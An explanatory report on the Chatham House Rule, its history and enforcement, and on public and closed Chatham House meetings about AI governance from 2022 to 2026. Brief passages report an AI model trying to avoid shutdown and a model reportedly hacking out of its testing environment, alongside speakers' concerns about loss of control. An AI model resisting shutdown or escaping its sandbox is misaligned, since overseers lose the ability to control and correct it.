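# Chatham House Meetings on AI and the Chatham House Rule

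## What does the Chatham House Rule allow and forbid?

Chatham House is a policy institute in London that studies international affairs. Its formal name is the Royal Institute of International Affairs. Its everyday name comes from its building at 10 St James's Square, once home to the prime minister William Pitt, Earl of Chatham. According to Chatham House's *Our history*, the British diplomat Lionel Curtis proposed such an institute on the sidelines of the 1919 Paris Peace Conference. It opened in 1920 and received a royal charter in 1926. It has around 6,000 members, and companies, embassies, universities and charities can also join. Nvidia and TikTok are among the corporate members. Its staff publish research, brief governments and run meetings, including public events and closed discussions on artificial intelligence. According to Chatham House's *About us*, the institute takes no position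 on policy, so views expressed there are the speakers' own.

Some of those people will speak frankly only if nobody can quote them by name, and the Chatham House Rule exists for them. It is a single sentence, which is why the institute objects to the plural "Rules". The current wording from Chatham House reads, "When a meeting, or part thereof, is held under the Chatham House Rule ..." The restriction therefore covers everyone at the meeting, including those who did not speak.

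The words "or part thereof" let an organiser put a speech on the record and the discussion after it under the Rule. Participants may use what they hear in many ways, such as repeating a remark, publishing it, basing a policy on it or making money from it. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a board member of the European Central Bank, gave a speech under the Rule to an audience that included hedge funds, which heard market-moving news hours before everyone else. People often mistakenly think the Rule forbids sharing anything said at a meeting. Wadds' *Chatham House Rule explained* (2017), a post by a public relations practitioner, tries to correct this mistake.

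The restriction covers employers so that people can speak for themselves. The institute's questions and answers, which the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024) reproduces for a conference, explain that participants can then express views their organisations may not share. A report that named the organisation would still attribute the view to it, and the organisation would soon work out whom it had sent. The rule covers attendance partly because a list of those present makes guessing much easier. Attending can also be sensitive in itself. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, says in its *Chatham House Rule* that participants at its events value the chance to learn about an issue without attracting attention.

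### From 1927 to the present wording

The Rule followed a breach of confidence by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell (1927) described an address by "a British diplomat lately returned from China" in *British folly in China*, an article for the American weekly *The Nation*. The diplomat had explained why the British were unpopular there without mentioning the killing of Chinese civilians. When Russell asked about the omission, the diplomat replied that the killings had not been an important factor. Russell did not name the diplomat and got the name of the host society wrong.

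Three weeks after publication, a Foreign Office official, George Mounsey, sent Curtis a letter of complaint. Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 124786* (2014) summarises the letter, in which Mounsey took the speaker to be a Mr. Rose and added that Russell was mistaken about who Rose was and what he had said. A job description and a recent journey had been enough for Mounsey to identify someone, even though, by his account, Russell had some of the facts wrong.

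In his reply of 30 March, quoted in Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 124788* (2014), Curtis admitted the "startling fact" that no written rule made the institute's proceedings private. A colleague was drafting one. Two days later the institute told Russell that the article had broken "the rule" against publishing any statement made there, and apologised for never having mentioned it (Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 124785*, 2014). Presumably the institute meant an understanding among members that was stricter than today's Rule. Today's Rule would have allowed Russell to publish the diplomat's answer, but the description of the diplomat would have been a problem.

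The institute revised the Rule in October 1992 and again in 2002. One of those revisions removed a further clause, which forbade participants to mention that information came from a meeting of the Institute, but sources differ on which revision it was. Vegter (2003), in *Chatham House Rule*, a forum post, gives 1992. However, the clause still appears in a printout of the institute's web page attached to Maguire (2001), *Workshops*, a report to the regional council in Wellington, New Zealand. On that page Chatham House describes the Rule as devised in 1927 and "refined in 1992", so the page must have been written after the 1992 revision. The printout is dated 14 March with an incomplete year, and was very probably made in March 2001, because the council had asked for guidelines on 8 March that year.

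The clause therefore outlived the 1992 revision. It was gone by June 2003, when Vegter gave the present wording as current. Only the 2002 revision falls in between, and Wikipedia's *Chatham House Rule*, in a copy archived in 2014, also dates the present wording to 2002. So the change came in 2002, and Vegter had the wrong revision.

Since then a participant has been free to write "at a Chatham House meeting last week, someone argued that...". Not every organisation has adopted this change. *The Chatham House Rule explained*, from Continuity Forum, which runs its own debates, keeps the ban on saying where the information came from. Participants in meetings elsewhere should listen to the text the organiser reads out, which may differ from the institute's.

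### Three conditions for a meeting

Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines three conditions, and the differences between them come down to what a participant may publish.

| Condition | May a participant publish what they heard? | May they name the speaker? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the record | Yes | Yes |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes, if it identifies nobody present | No |
| Off the record | No | No |

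The institute uses "off the record" only for cases where the Rule is not strict enough. Its definition bars publication but does not stop a listener from acting privately on what they heard. Elsewhere people use the phrase loosely, sometimes for the Rule itself, so attendees may want to ask what an organiser means by it.

Most of the institute's meetings are on the record. According to the code, only a small proportion use the Rule, and some events mix conditions. The 2001 web page said that Chatham House seldom used the Rule for its large general meetings and used it more often for small ones, where the subject was politically sensitive or somebody was presenting unfinished work. Chatham House's *Terms and conditions* for members say the institute occasionally invokes the Rule at the speaker's request. The code adds that a meeting where everyone is happy with publicity does not need the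 Rule, and that routine staff meetings are very unlikely to use it.

### An invented example

In this invented case, twenty people attend a roundtable on AI testing held under the Rule. Six work for AI companies, and the others are officials, academics, campaigners and one journalist. An employee of one company tells the group that the company cut short a safety test to keep a launch date.

The journalist may publish the remark as "A participant at a Chatham House roundtable said that an AI company had cut short a safety test", but may not name the company in that sentence, because it is the speaker's affiliation. Read literally, the Rule may let the journalist report that this company cut short a test without mentioning the roundtable, since the information is free to use. But colleagues at the company know who went to the roundtable, and the institute's answers, as the Ammonia Energy Association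 gives them, rule out identifying who said what "either explicitly or implicitly". It is better to treat the remark as a lead and establish the fact from a document or a second source. Even then, calling all the companies would give away less than calling only one the next morning, which would reveal to that company that somebody had talked.

A regulator who was present may also act on the remark, such as by asking every company for its testing records or writing a minimum test length into guidance. The regulator may not tell colleagues who spoke, since the Rule makes no exception for them. The Rule does not override a statute that obliges the regulator to report what it learns or to release its notes. Similarly, the Wellington council normally kept the public out of its workshops, citing the Rule, but Maguire advised that workshop papers remained open to official-information requests and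 that the council could withhold them only on statutory grounds.

The rival may use the information, whether to lengthen its own tests or to shorten them now that a competitor has done so. Its employee may tell the board that one company cut a test short, but not which one. The employee still knows, and can give advice with that in mind. For the speaker, this is probably the largest gap in the Rule, because it restricts only what people pass on and not how the nineteen who heard the remark first-hand use it themselves. According to the code, the Rule is also not meant to conflict with competition legislation, so it doesn't protect rivals who discuss launch dates.

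Suppose the journalist wants a livelier sentence and attributes the remark to "an AI company employee." That narrows the possible speakers from twenty people to six. If the article adds that the company released a model last month, and only two of the six work for companies that did, the speaker must be one of those two. If it also mentions that the test stopped after nine days of a planned thirty, anyone inside the company can identify the speaker without being given a name. *Off the record or not*, a post by the public relations agency Cognito, notes that when a software employee reveals that the firm is discounting, the likely source is often apparent. A cautious reporter would write that commercial deadlines sometimes shorten safety tests. That protects the speaker but is much less useful, because no reader can check it.

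### Attendee lists, social media and recordings

Chatham House says organisers may circulate an attendee list among the participants but not beyond them. An outsider with the list could combine it with details in a journalist's report and identify a speaker by elimination.

Speakers get slightly different treatment because an organiser sometimes has to name them to publicise the meeting. This is in tension with the text of the Rule, which covers the identity of every participant. The institute relies on the spirit of the Rule, which is mainly about what people pass on afterwards. On that reading, organisers can name a speaker in an advance programme, as long as no report attributes a particular remark to that speaker.

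The same principle applies to social media posts. The Cove's *We cannot solve our problems with the same thinking that created them*, an Australian Army article, advises presenters to tell their audience that they can post as long as they identify nobody. Posting during a meeting is riskier than posting later, because a reader with the agenda can match the time of the post to whoever was speaking.

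Speakers can presumably identify themselves as the source of their own remarks, since the anonymity is meant to protect them, although the Rule's wording makes no exception for this. They still may not name the person who answered them. If five of the six company employees in the invented case announced what they had said, the sixth would have little anonymity left.

The Rule is harder to apply to recording, because it forbids revealing identities but doesn't mention recording. A recording that nobody shares doesn't violate the Rule's wording. But it creates a file linking names to remarks, which someone could later leak or a court could demand. AI note-takers routinely make such files, and some send them out automatically. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes an American case in which an AI note-taker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made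 after a participant had left the meeting.

The institute's code has no provision on AI note-takers. Resources for the Future (RFF) records confidential meetings only to help with note-taking, and the notes leave out speakers' identities and affiliations, whether a person or an AI system takes them. Only participants can request the notes. RFF also limits the circulation of speaker lists and agendas by email, so that nobody can forward them. An organiser who copied this practice would need to check that the software drops the names, since labelling each speaker is a standard feature of such tools.

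### Enforcement

The Rule is an agreement that participants make beforehand, and it has no legal force unless a contract gives it some. For example, the contract between Chatham House and its members allows the institute to immediately end the membership of anyone who breaks the Rule. The Rule also cannot remove existing legal duties. If the employee in the invented case had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, speaking under the Rule would not excuse the breach.

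The Rule depends on prior agreement, so the code specifies how organisers should obtain it. They should decide at the outset whether the Rule covers all or part of the meeting, record that in writing, and either read the Rule out in full or send it in advance. Anyone present may ask at any stage whether it applies.

When someone complains of a breach, at least two senior staff review the case. They may settle it with an apology or a warning letter, or ask the chief executive to revoke the person's membership, and the member then has 21 working days to appeal. The Chatham House (2024) code for members already threatened guests with exclusion. The current code applies to non-members throughout, and Chatham House warns that those who break the Rule may not be welcome back. This matters for AI meetings because an official or a company researcher may well attend by invitation and have no membership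 to lose.

The institute accepts no responsibility for breaches at events it does not host, where the organiser decides the penalty. On the 2001 web page, Chatham House conceded that without sanctions the Rule depends on people seeing it as "morally binding". Exclusion works best on people who want to come back and could be kept away. The Cove points out that the army can hardly exclude soldiers from courses they must take for promotion. Exclusion also requires the organiser to know who broke the Rule, and a participant who passes a name to a reporter will usually ask the reporter for anonymity.

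## What has been said about AI at Chatham House in public, and by whom?

Most of Chatham House's public events on AI are on the record. The institute films them and publishes transcripts of some. AI is a small part of its programme. Chatham House's *Annual review 2025/26* (2026) reports more than 300 public and private events for the year, on all subjects, while the institute's list of past technology events has five on AI between October 2025 and autumn 2026.

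### Before the Bletchley Park summit

Chatham House held a discussion of the UK's role in governing AI in 2023, apparently in June, judging by the announcements that speakers described as recent. The British government was then in the early stages of preparing the first AI Safety Summit, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change were partners in the event. The speakers were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; Tony Blair, the former prime minister; and Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and president of the British Chambers of Commerce. According to Chatham House's transcript, Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, said in a video that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give access to their models for safety research.

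Brad Smith compared AI to the printing press, and Blair compared it to the Industrial Revolution. Lane Fox agreed about the scale of the change but found the products patchy. That morning she had asked a chatbot what the three speakers had in common outside technology, and it answered that they all liked going to the beach, which surprised Blair and Smith.

Bronwen Maddox, the institute's director, asked whether governments should create a new agency to regulate AI, and all three speakers said yes. Lane Fox thought it might need to exist for only five years, long enough to put the skills into existing departments. Smith, who went furthest, wanted to require companies to get a licence for certain foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, and for uses such as controlling critical infrastructure. He also wanted an international agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI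 had suggested the nuclear watchdog as a model, but Smith leaned towards the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose common safety process lets aircraft fly between 192 countries. If ten countries each demanded a different process, he argued, developers would get in each other's way and make mistakes.

"Let's get the companies under control," Smith said, and Maddox remarked that this was coming from the president of one. Nobody asked Smith whether licences might also keep out smaller competitors, which is the obvious worry when a large company asks for them.

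The speakers disagreed more about jobs. Blair expected businesses to make many people redundant, in white-collar work as much as elsewhere, and asked Smith whether new jobs would make up for the lost ones. Smith was sure they would, and gave the example of prompt engineers, who learn how to get useful work out of AI systems. One new occupation is weak evidence for a claim about the whole labour market. Lane Fox had already said that some businesses in her organisation were telling her they had cut half their team.

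Maddox began with technology leaders' warnings that AI might threaten the human race, and online audience members also asked about them. None of the three said directly whether they believed the warnings.

In late October, a week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio spoke on a Chatham House panel about what the summit could achieve. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI. The other panellists were Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society; Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science; Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor; and Katie O'Donovan, who ran public policy at Google UK. Olivia O'Sullivan of Chatham House chaired.

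In Chatham House's transcript, Bengio names three kinds of danger. People could misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons, AI could destabilise democracy, finance or the job market, and humans could lose control of it. He links all three to one technical problem, that nobody knows how to build a system that reliably behaves as its makers intend. Meanwhile, he says, companies are racing each other and safety is not their priority.

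Bennett thought the summit's focus on the most advanced models was too narrow because algorithms already made decisions about people. She doubted that British regulators could supervise those algorithms. O'Donovan was more confident in the regulators, and said they were already dealing with the AI in everyday products. As an example of an everyday harm, Kleinman said a mother had told her that a school accused her 14-year-old son of using ChatGPT for an essay, and he had no way to prove that he hadn't. Bennett still said that she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes.

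A master's student in the audience asked about monitoring computing power. Bengio said that only about three companies in the world could make the necessary chips and fewer than a handful could train the largest models, so a government could track both. It could then require a licence and stop a purchase of, say, 20,000 chips until it had looked more closely. He admitted that this would help only with the risks from the most advanced systems. He also wanted to make companies liable for harm, to frighten them into spending more on safety.

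Meg Davis, a professor at Warwick, asked whether companies were shaping the rules to protect their own interests, a question nobody had put to Brad Smith in June. Kleinman said that companies lobbied constantly, and that rules appealed to them because a company that has followed the rules can disclaim responsibility when something goes wrong. She still wanted them included in the discussions because they knew what they were building. She also thought it would be "mad" to leave China out of the summit, and worried about a cosy room of American technology companies that all knew each other.

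O'Donovan and Innes disagreed about elections. O'Donovan argued that Britain already had robust electoral law, which applied to social media posts just as it did to leaflets. Innes replied that personalised messages, tested on huge numbers of citizens, were not like leaflets, and that things now moved too fast for people to check every fact.

O'Sullivan asked the panel about a remark made at a Chatham House event the week before, that democracies move too slowly to govern AI easily and that agreements among many countries take even longer. She credited it only to "a participant", as the Rule would have required.

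Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked from the audience whether anyone could measure the harm that AI causes. Bengio said that for much of it the answer was "a big no". The following Monday, 30 October, the ICRC and the British Computer Society held an event with Chatham House on AI in armed conflict. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and humanitarianism at Chatham House event*, the discussion covered how to protect people caught up in war from the dangers of AI, and how humanitarian organisations might use it. Drew said afterwards that the summit should consider people in conflict zones. The summit focused on frontier models, which left little room for that subject.

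### Google's James Manyika on risk and the UN

On 12 December 2024, the day after Google announced its Gemini 2.0 models, the institute hosted James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society. Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* columnist and provost of King's College, Cambridge, interviewed him.

Tett told the audience that the conversation was on the record but that the lunch afterwards would be "off the record, Chatham House Rule". The institute defines these as two different conditions, so her announcement left it unclear whether guests could publish anything they heard at lunch. Other people surely treat the two as the same, since an experienced journalist did so on the institute's own stage.

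In Chatham House's transcript, Manyika described several kinds of AI risk. The first was performance failures, when a system is unsafe or makes things up. The second was misuse, whether by two people in a garage, a terrorist group, a company or a government. He also expected complicated changes to education and work, which could turn out well or badly. Colleagues from poorer countries had persuaded him to add "missed use", the harm of not using AI where it would help. As an example, he said that 30 to 40% of people with tuberculosis go undiagnosed in much of the world, and that Google had worked on an AI tool to diagnose it in Zambia and India.

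An online viewer asked about loss of control, citing a headline from the week before about an OpenAI model that had tried to avoid being shut down. Manyika did not think the technology was "anywhere close" to that danger, but he said people should work on it now even if the chance were 0.0001%. Working on such an unlikely danger only makes sense if the harm would be enormous, so he seems to have agreed with Bengio about the stakes but not about how near the danger was.

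Manyika had recently co-chaired a United Nations advisory body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries. Tett was sceptical that the UN could do much. Manyika answered that people could argue about how effective its agencies were, but that there was nowhere else for every country to meet and hear what the others think. The body's members had agreed quickly that AI governance should be based on human rights, international law and the public interest, but they argued about whether to create a new treaty or agency.

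Governments had already signed up to those principles in other UN documents, so agreeing to them again required little. They did not agree on a treaty or an agency, either of which would have imposed binding obligations. Manyika's experience is therefore decent evidence that the UN can convene a discussion of AI, which is all he claimed, but weak evidence that it could regulate AI.

Tett also pressed Manyika on why so few companies controlled the research. He said the most successful methods needed huge amounts of computing power, which universities could not afford, and he expected smaller and more efficient models to reduce this concentration. The journalist Robert Peston asked what would happen to family doctors if chatbots became better at diagnosis. Manyika replied that the world had too few doctors, so AI that made them more productive would mean more treatment, not fewer doctors. This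 is plausible for medicine, where waiting lists are long, but the argument doesn't apply to work for which demand is limited.

### What AI could do in October 2025

Alex Krasodomski, who directs the institute's Digital Society Programme, opened the event of 2 October 2025 by telling the audience they were on the record, "contrary to being at Chatham House". The speakers were Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, and Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic who studied what AI might soon be able to do. Krasodomski asked them how good the technology really was. Their figures describe the models of that autumn, and models have improved a great deal since.

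He was puzzled that AI could compete with top mathematicians and still fail at simple errands. In the Chatham House (2025) transcript, Goldfarb-Tarrant says the best models scored about 70% on a standard test of AI agents, which involved shopping and airline tasks such as changing a ticket.

Her explanation was that tests often handicap the humans. In some studies AI had produced better research ideas than scientists, but the scientists had to write theirs alone at a computer, when they normally get ideas by talking to colleagues. Examiners ask people to paraphrase a passage because someone who can do it has probably understood it. But language models learn to paraphrase as a basic part of their training, and even poor ones could do it ten years earlier, so the same test reveals little about whether they understand.

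Biggs thought people made too much of the failures. If a model gets 95% of a task right, simple code or a human check may catch the rest and make the whole system reliable. He cared about how many tasks had reached that point, and the number went up with every new model. He expected it to keep rising "until there is nothing left".

Goldfarb-Tarrant disagreed, saying she thought language models would always be prone to confusing facts because they work with probabilities. Biggs said that AI made him more than ten times as productive on some tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant said it had changed little in her own work, because verifying an answer usually took her longer than producing one herself. Both accounts can be true, and if so, AI's effect on a job depends a good deal on how easily someone can check the results.

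Goldfarb-Tarrant concluded from this that criminals may benefit from an unreliable technology before honest businesses do. A company cannot use a system that books the wrong flight one time in twenty, but a fraudster who sends thousands of deceptive messages can tolerate some failures. Biggs had already described people using AI to find victims for scams on a scale they could not have managed alone.

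They also disagreed on whether AI would keep improving mainly through more data and computing power. Biggs said it would. Goldfarb-Tarrant had heard the same prediction about machine translation in 2010 and expected progress to come from better training methods and better ways to verify results.

She thought the EU was right to have an AI Act, but that the Act was "too specific" in the wrong places. She called it "dumb" to decide which models to regulate by how much computation went into training them, because law changes slowly and any such threshold soon goes out of date. Bengio's plan of two years earlier also relied on computing power, but it is easier to defend because he wanted to use that measure to find out who was building the largest systems, and to let regulators judge the dangers separately.

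### Control and dependence in 2026

The public events of 2026 were mostly about who controls AI and what countries without leading AI companies can do about it. On 5 March the institute hosted Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI and online safety, who according to Computer Weekly is a parliamentary under secretary, the most junior kind of minister. Chatham House's announcement, *Where does the UK sit in the global race for AI leadership?* (2026), described three races: between laboratories to build the best models, between countries to spread AI through their economies, and between the United States and China. Narayan's subject was the options these races left for a country like the UK after the AI summit in Delhi that February.

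A panel on 20 April covered AI companies and national security. According to Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026), the panel was prompted by the US government's decision earlier that year to designate Anthropic a national security threat, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Speakers from research, journalism, the military and industry discussed who controls AI when a government and a company fundamentally disagree, and who is accountable when military decisions rely on a private system. The Howard Baker Forum ran the panel with the institute as part of one of its own programmes.

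Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, spoke on 3 September about whether Europe could compete in AI. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she argued that Europe should treat computing power as Finland treats grain, fuel and medicine, which it stockpiles for emergencies. She acknowledged that nobody can stockpile computing power, and proposed that European allies work out which systems they cannot do without, agree what must stay available in a crisis, and test the arrangements beforehand. In her view, Europe needed to ensure that nobody could switch off a critical part of its supply, but it did not need to build the most advanced models.

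She added that this risk "should not be overestimated", because a supplier that cut off its customers would lose them to competitors. This is a reasonable point about companies, but less reassuring about governments, which may order a company to stop supplying a country however much business it would lose.

Valtonen also took loss of control more seriously than Manyika had. She cited reports from that summer that an advanced model had hacked its way out of its testing environment while pursuing the objective it had been given. She said the world needed the ability to enforce existing principles, not a new legal philosophy. She proposed a network of companies, national AI safety institutes, security authorities and independent researchers who would test models and warn each other of problems. In June 2023 all three speakers had wanted a new agency, and Brad Smith had also wanted licences.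 Valtonen said she did not want "another large institution", but did not explain who would make a company act on the network's warnings.

In the autumn, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, continued her themes in an address on what he called democratic technology leadership. Another panel asked whether the AI boom was a bubble.

### AI at the London Conference

AI has had a small place at the London Conference, the institute's main annual event. The tenth edition, held in June 2025 (Chatham House, 2025), included four parallel "spotlight" sessions, one of which was "AI – key players and who will prevail?" The speakers were Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, Rohit Chopra, a former director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*. Krasodomski chaired. The programme put this session under the Rule, along with those on critical minerals and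 war, and only the session on democratic resilience was on the record. The public therefore knows who spoke about AI and what the questions were, but attendees may not reveal who gave which answer.

Chatham House's *London conference 2026* (2026), which describes the conference held on 9 July, mentions AI once, alongside environmental change, as a newer challenge that might need a coordinated response. The conference included a panel on what competition in AI means for global power, with Nicole Isaac of the networking equipment maker Cisco and Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's head of UK policy. Of the five conference sessions highlighted in the annual review, this is the only one about AI.

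Isaac and McGregor also appear in the review's list of the year's speakers. The institute notes that some of those people spoke under the Rule but does not say which.

### Who speaks and who asks questions

Fourteen named people, not counting the chairs and Tett, spoke at six of these events: the two main discussions of 2023, the Manyika interview, the October 2025 discussion, and the events with Narayan and Valtonen. Five worked for AI companies (two for Google and one each for Microsoft, Cohere and Anthropic), three were serving ministers, and three (Bengio, Bennett and Innes) came from universities or research institutes. The other three were Blair, Lane Fox and Kleinman.

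The other events of 2025 and 2026 included more people from companies and government. London Tech Week's *Fringe Events 2026* (2026), for example, lists a discussion at the institute on 9 June about AI and work. Its speakers included Blake Lawit of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Minouche Shafik, the prime minister's chief economic adviser. Krasodomski and O'Sullivan, both from the institute, appeared most often, each taking part in two of the events described here.

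The named speakers included no trade unionists and nobody from OpenAI. None worked for an organisation based in Asia, Africa or Latin America, although China came up at every event that has a published text. Manyika, who grew up in Zimbabwe, came closest to speaking for those regions, but he spoke as a Google executive.

People from those places did take part from the audience. A viewer in Zimbabwe asked Manyika why programmes that let outsiders try new AI systems were almost exclusively for people in the United States and Britain. Manyika talked about Google's research centre in Ghana and its work in Kenya and Zambia, but did not answer the question.

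## What happens in the closed AI meetings, and what reaches the public?

Unlike the public events, the closed meetings have no public transcripts. The public gets an agenda, a summary without names, a news release or a line of thanks in a research paper, and sometimes more than one of these. A closed meeting isn't necessarily held under the Rule. Organisers have said publicly that it covered only two of the meetings described below, a conference in February 2026 and another in November 2025.

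### Human rights in Geneva

In May 2022 Chatham House convened a roundtable on AI and human rights at the Villa Moynier in Geneva. The Geneva Human Rights Platform hosted it. The Platform is part of the Geneva Academy, which specialises in humanitarian and human rights law. The roundtable was part of Chatham House's Human Rights Pathways project, which the Swiss foreign ministry funded. According to Geneva Academy's *Experts Discuss the Role of Human Rights in AI Governance* (2022), the project brings together academics, diplomats, civil society, companies and international organisations. The Academy quoted two organisers, Felix Kirchmeier of the Platform and Chanu Peiris of Chatham House, but named no other participant and did not say whether the Rule applied.

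The Academy had already counted more than 170 sets of principles on AI ethics, and many initiatives to govern AI barely mentioned human rights. Kirchmeier said participants had discussed which troubling forms of AI to prohibit, how to audit and oversee the rest, how transparent AI should be, and what remedies people should have when it harms them. Another concern was that human rights specialists and technologists were talking in "separate but parallel" worlds.

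Peiris promised a report reflecting all these groups' contributions, and a research paper followed in January 2023. In *AI governance and human rights*, Jones (2023) argued that human rights law should be the baseline for governing AI. Governments have already agreed to it, courts have spent decades interpreting it, and it includes tests for weighing one person's rights against other interests. In Jones's view, voluntary ethics principles leave companies unsure which standard to meet and often give the public no way to complain. She wanted governments to include human rights conditions in their contracts for AI systems, and the UN to publish a companion to its guiding principles on business and human rights.

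The paper covers much the same ground as the roundtable, including audits, transparency and remedies. Jones thanks "all the participants" in Geneva without naming them. She also thanks her interviewees and everyone who attended a London meeting that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law convened the following month, so outsiders can't tell which conversation produced a particular idea.

Jones recommends a new forum to bring technologists and human rights specialists together, and her footnote credits a dialogue on digital democracy in Montreux in November 2021. A reader could easily credit the Geneva roundtable instead, because the recommendation sounds like a response to the worry about parallel worlds. The roundtable may have strengthened the recommendation, but people had already discussed it in Montreux.

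### Data equity with Google DeepMind

In 2023 Chatham House ran a roundtable on data equity with Google DeepMind, as part of a series that the company designed with partner organisations. According to Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, each of the nine roundtables in the series resulted in a written report, and the participants came from civil society, universities, advocacy groups, governments, start-ups and other companies.

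Neither figure is quite right. According to a footnote in *What We Learned*, another part of the company's account, one of the nine was a workshop with the Brookings Institution and another was an exhibition with the art school Central Saint Martins. The Chatham House report, on data equity and data governance, was apparently still "coming soon" when the company listed the others. The account may be an unfinished draft, since Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project* contains the placeholder "COPY TBC" mid-sentence. A report on the roundtable could have appeared later.

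The public does have the company's findings from the whole series. In *Opportunities & Risks*, Google DeepMind describes data equity as a commitment to justice and inclusivity at every step of a data project, not only in its results. The datasets available for training AI do not fully represent the world's population, and many carry historical biases. Some countries collect far less data than others, or collect it to a different standard. Publishing data doesn't solve this by itself, because incompatible formats or a lack of skills can make the data unusable. Participants also worried about privacy, since someone could use a person's data against them.

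The remedies in *Pathways & Ideas* include common standards and new institutions for documenting and sharing data, reporting requirements for transparency, and training for data specialists, especially in poorer countries. The company also wants to attract talented people to the unglamorous work of organising data.

These findings are what one would expect from a roundtable on data equity, but they could have come from other roundtables in the series, which also discussed data. In these chapters, Google DeepMind quotes several partners' reports by name, including those of the Royal Society of Arts and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but never quotes Chatham House's. The findings therefore can't be reliably presented as conclusions of the Chatham House meeting.

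Google DeepMind makes modest claims about what the series achieved. It counts starting the conversation and connecting people among the best outcomes, and reports that some participants went on to pursue ideas together. It gives no example of a law or product that changed as a result. It also acknowledges that a single partner might have made the series more consistent, that discussion of generative AI left too little room for other kinds of AI, and that participants sometimes found it easier to agree on existing problems than on future ones.

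Google DeepMind helped design the meeting and worked with its partners on the reading that participants received beforehand. It found that this reading influenced how participants framed the discussion. The company does not say who paid for the Chatham House roundtable or whether the Rule applied.

### The Taskforce and the nine essays

Google also worked with the institute on a longer project, which Chatham House's *Responsible AI and Society* describes. Google and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, helped fund the project. It started from the problem that people outside the industry often cannot judge whether an AI developer is following its own principles, so the work might make companies like Google easier to check.

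The institute also set up a group of outside experts, the Responsible AI Taskforce. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from a public session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) on 11 October 2023, which Chatham House organised with Google and the office of the UN youth envoy. IGF's *Community-driven Responsible AI* (2023), the proposal for that session, describes an "AI Taskforce" that brings together voices from six continents, and later calls it the "High-Level Taskforce on AI & Society". All three names presumably refer to the same group. Chatham House does not mention the Taskforce on the project's page, so the link between the Taskforce and the project is inferred from their shared subject, their timing and Google's involvement.

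The organisers published a report of the IGF session, whose main argument was that protecting individual rights is not enough because AI also affects communities. The report doesn't attribute any points to speakers, although the session was public and the programme lists their names. A summary without names is therefore not evidence that the Rule applied. The organisers had also planned to poll participants with Pol.is, an online tool for large group discussions, and to publish the results in the session summary, but the report doesn't include any.

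They had also promised a paper, which was probably the collection of nine essays that Chatham House published in June 2024. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) aims to answer questions that the institute had gathered from its network of experts the year before. Two of the ten contributors mention in their biographies that they belong to the Taskforce. They are Arthur Gwagwa, a human rights lawyer and researcher at Utrecht University, and Micaela Mantegna, an Argentine video game lawyer who works on AI ethics.

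The most ambitious proposals would create new public institutions. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute examined the case for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory that would pool computing power and draw researchers away from private companies. Brandon Jackson proposed a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC. It would build useful public tools, pay for its training data and have a charter to protect its independence. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who chaired the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty, explained what the treaty could contribute. The treaty sets binding principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can adapt their own laws to it. Other contributors wanted to change who builds AI and for whom. Kathleen Siminyu wrote about African communities making tools in their own languages, Alek Tarkowski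 defended open-source development, and Gwagwa argued that AI systems must embed the values of historically oppressed peoples. Mantegna set out an ethical framework for AI.

Mira Lane and Stacey King of Google wrote the final essay, the only one by employees of an AI company. They recommended that governments and companies start with existing laws on matters such as privacy and competition, work together to fill the gaps, and give outside researchers access to computing power and data. They also wrote that leaving critical decisions solely to AI developers was "not an option".

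Alex Krasodomski, who edited the collection, thanks the Taskforce in the acknowledgements and says that Google Search's support made the publication possible. Readers can therefore see that the funder's employees wrote one of the essays, but not what the Taskforce did. It might have suggested topics, criticised drafts or merely introduced the authors to each other. The Public AI Network, a coalition that makes the case for public investment in AI, is a likelier source for at least one proposal, Jackson's plan for a public AI corporation. Jackson worked for the network, and Krasodomski was a fellow there. The plan fits the network's aims so well that there is no need to assume it came from a closed meeting.

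None of these descriptions of the Taskforce comes with a membership list, meeting dates or minutes, and none mentions the Rule. The Taskforce might have met under the Rule or some other condition, or worked mostly by email.

### Parliamentarians in London

Organisers of an invitation-only meeting can still disclose who attended. From 28 to 30 January 2025, the Digital Society Programme and the UK branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association held a workshop on AI and security at the UK parliament. Thirty parliamentarians from 15 legislatures took part, according to a Chatham House news release (2025).

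On the first day, Lord Kamall, a member of the House of Lords, led a discussion with Krasodomski on AI governance, including how control of training data may become a source of power. The MPs Dawn Butler, Feryal Clark and Chi Onwurah joined other sessions and panels. Topics included AI-generated disinformation, military uses of AI, and how international law could encourage responsible use.

The release quoted two visiting members. Teanau Tuiono of the New Zealand parliament said the event had helped members share concerns, including the growing imbalance of power between states and technology companies. Mike Jackson, from Jersey's assembly, said he planned to apply what he had learned to the areas of government he was responsible for.

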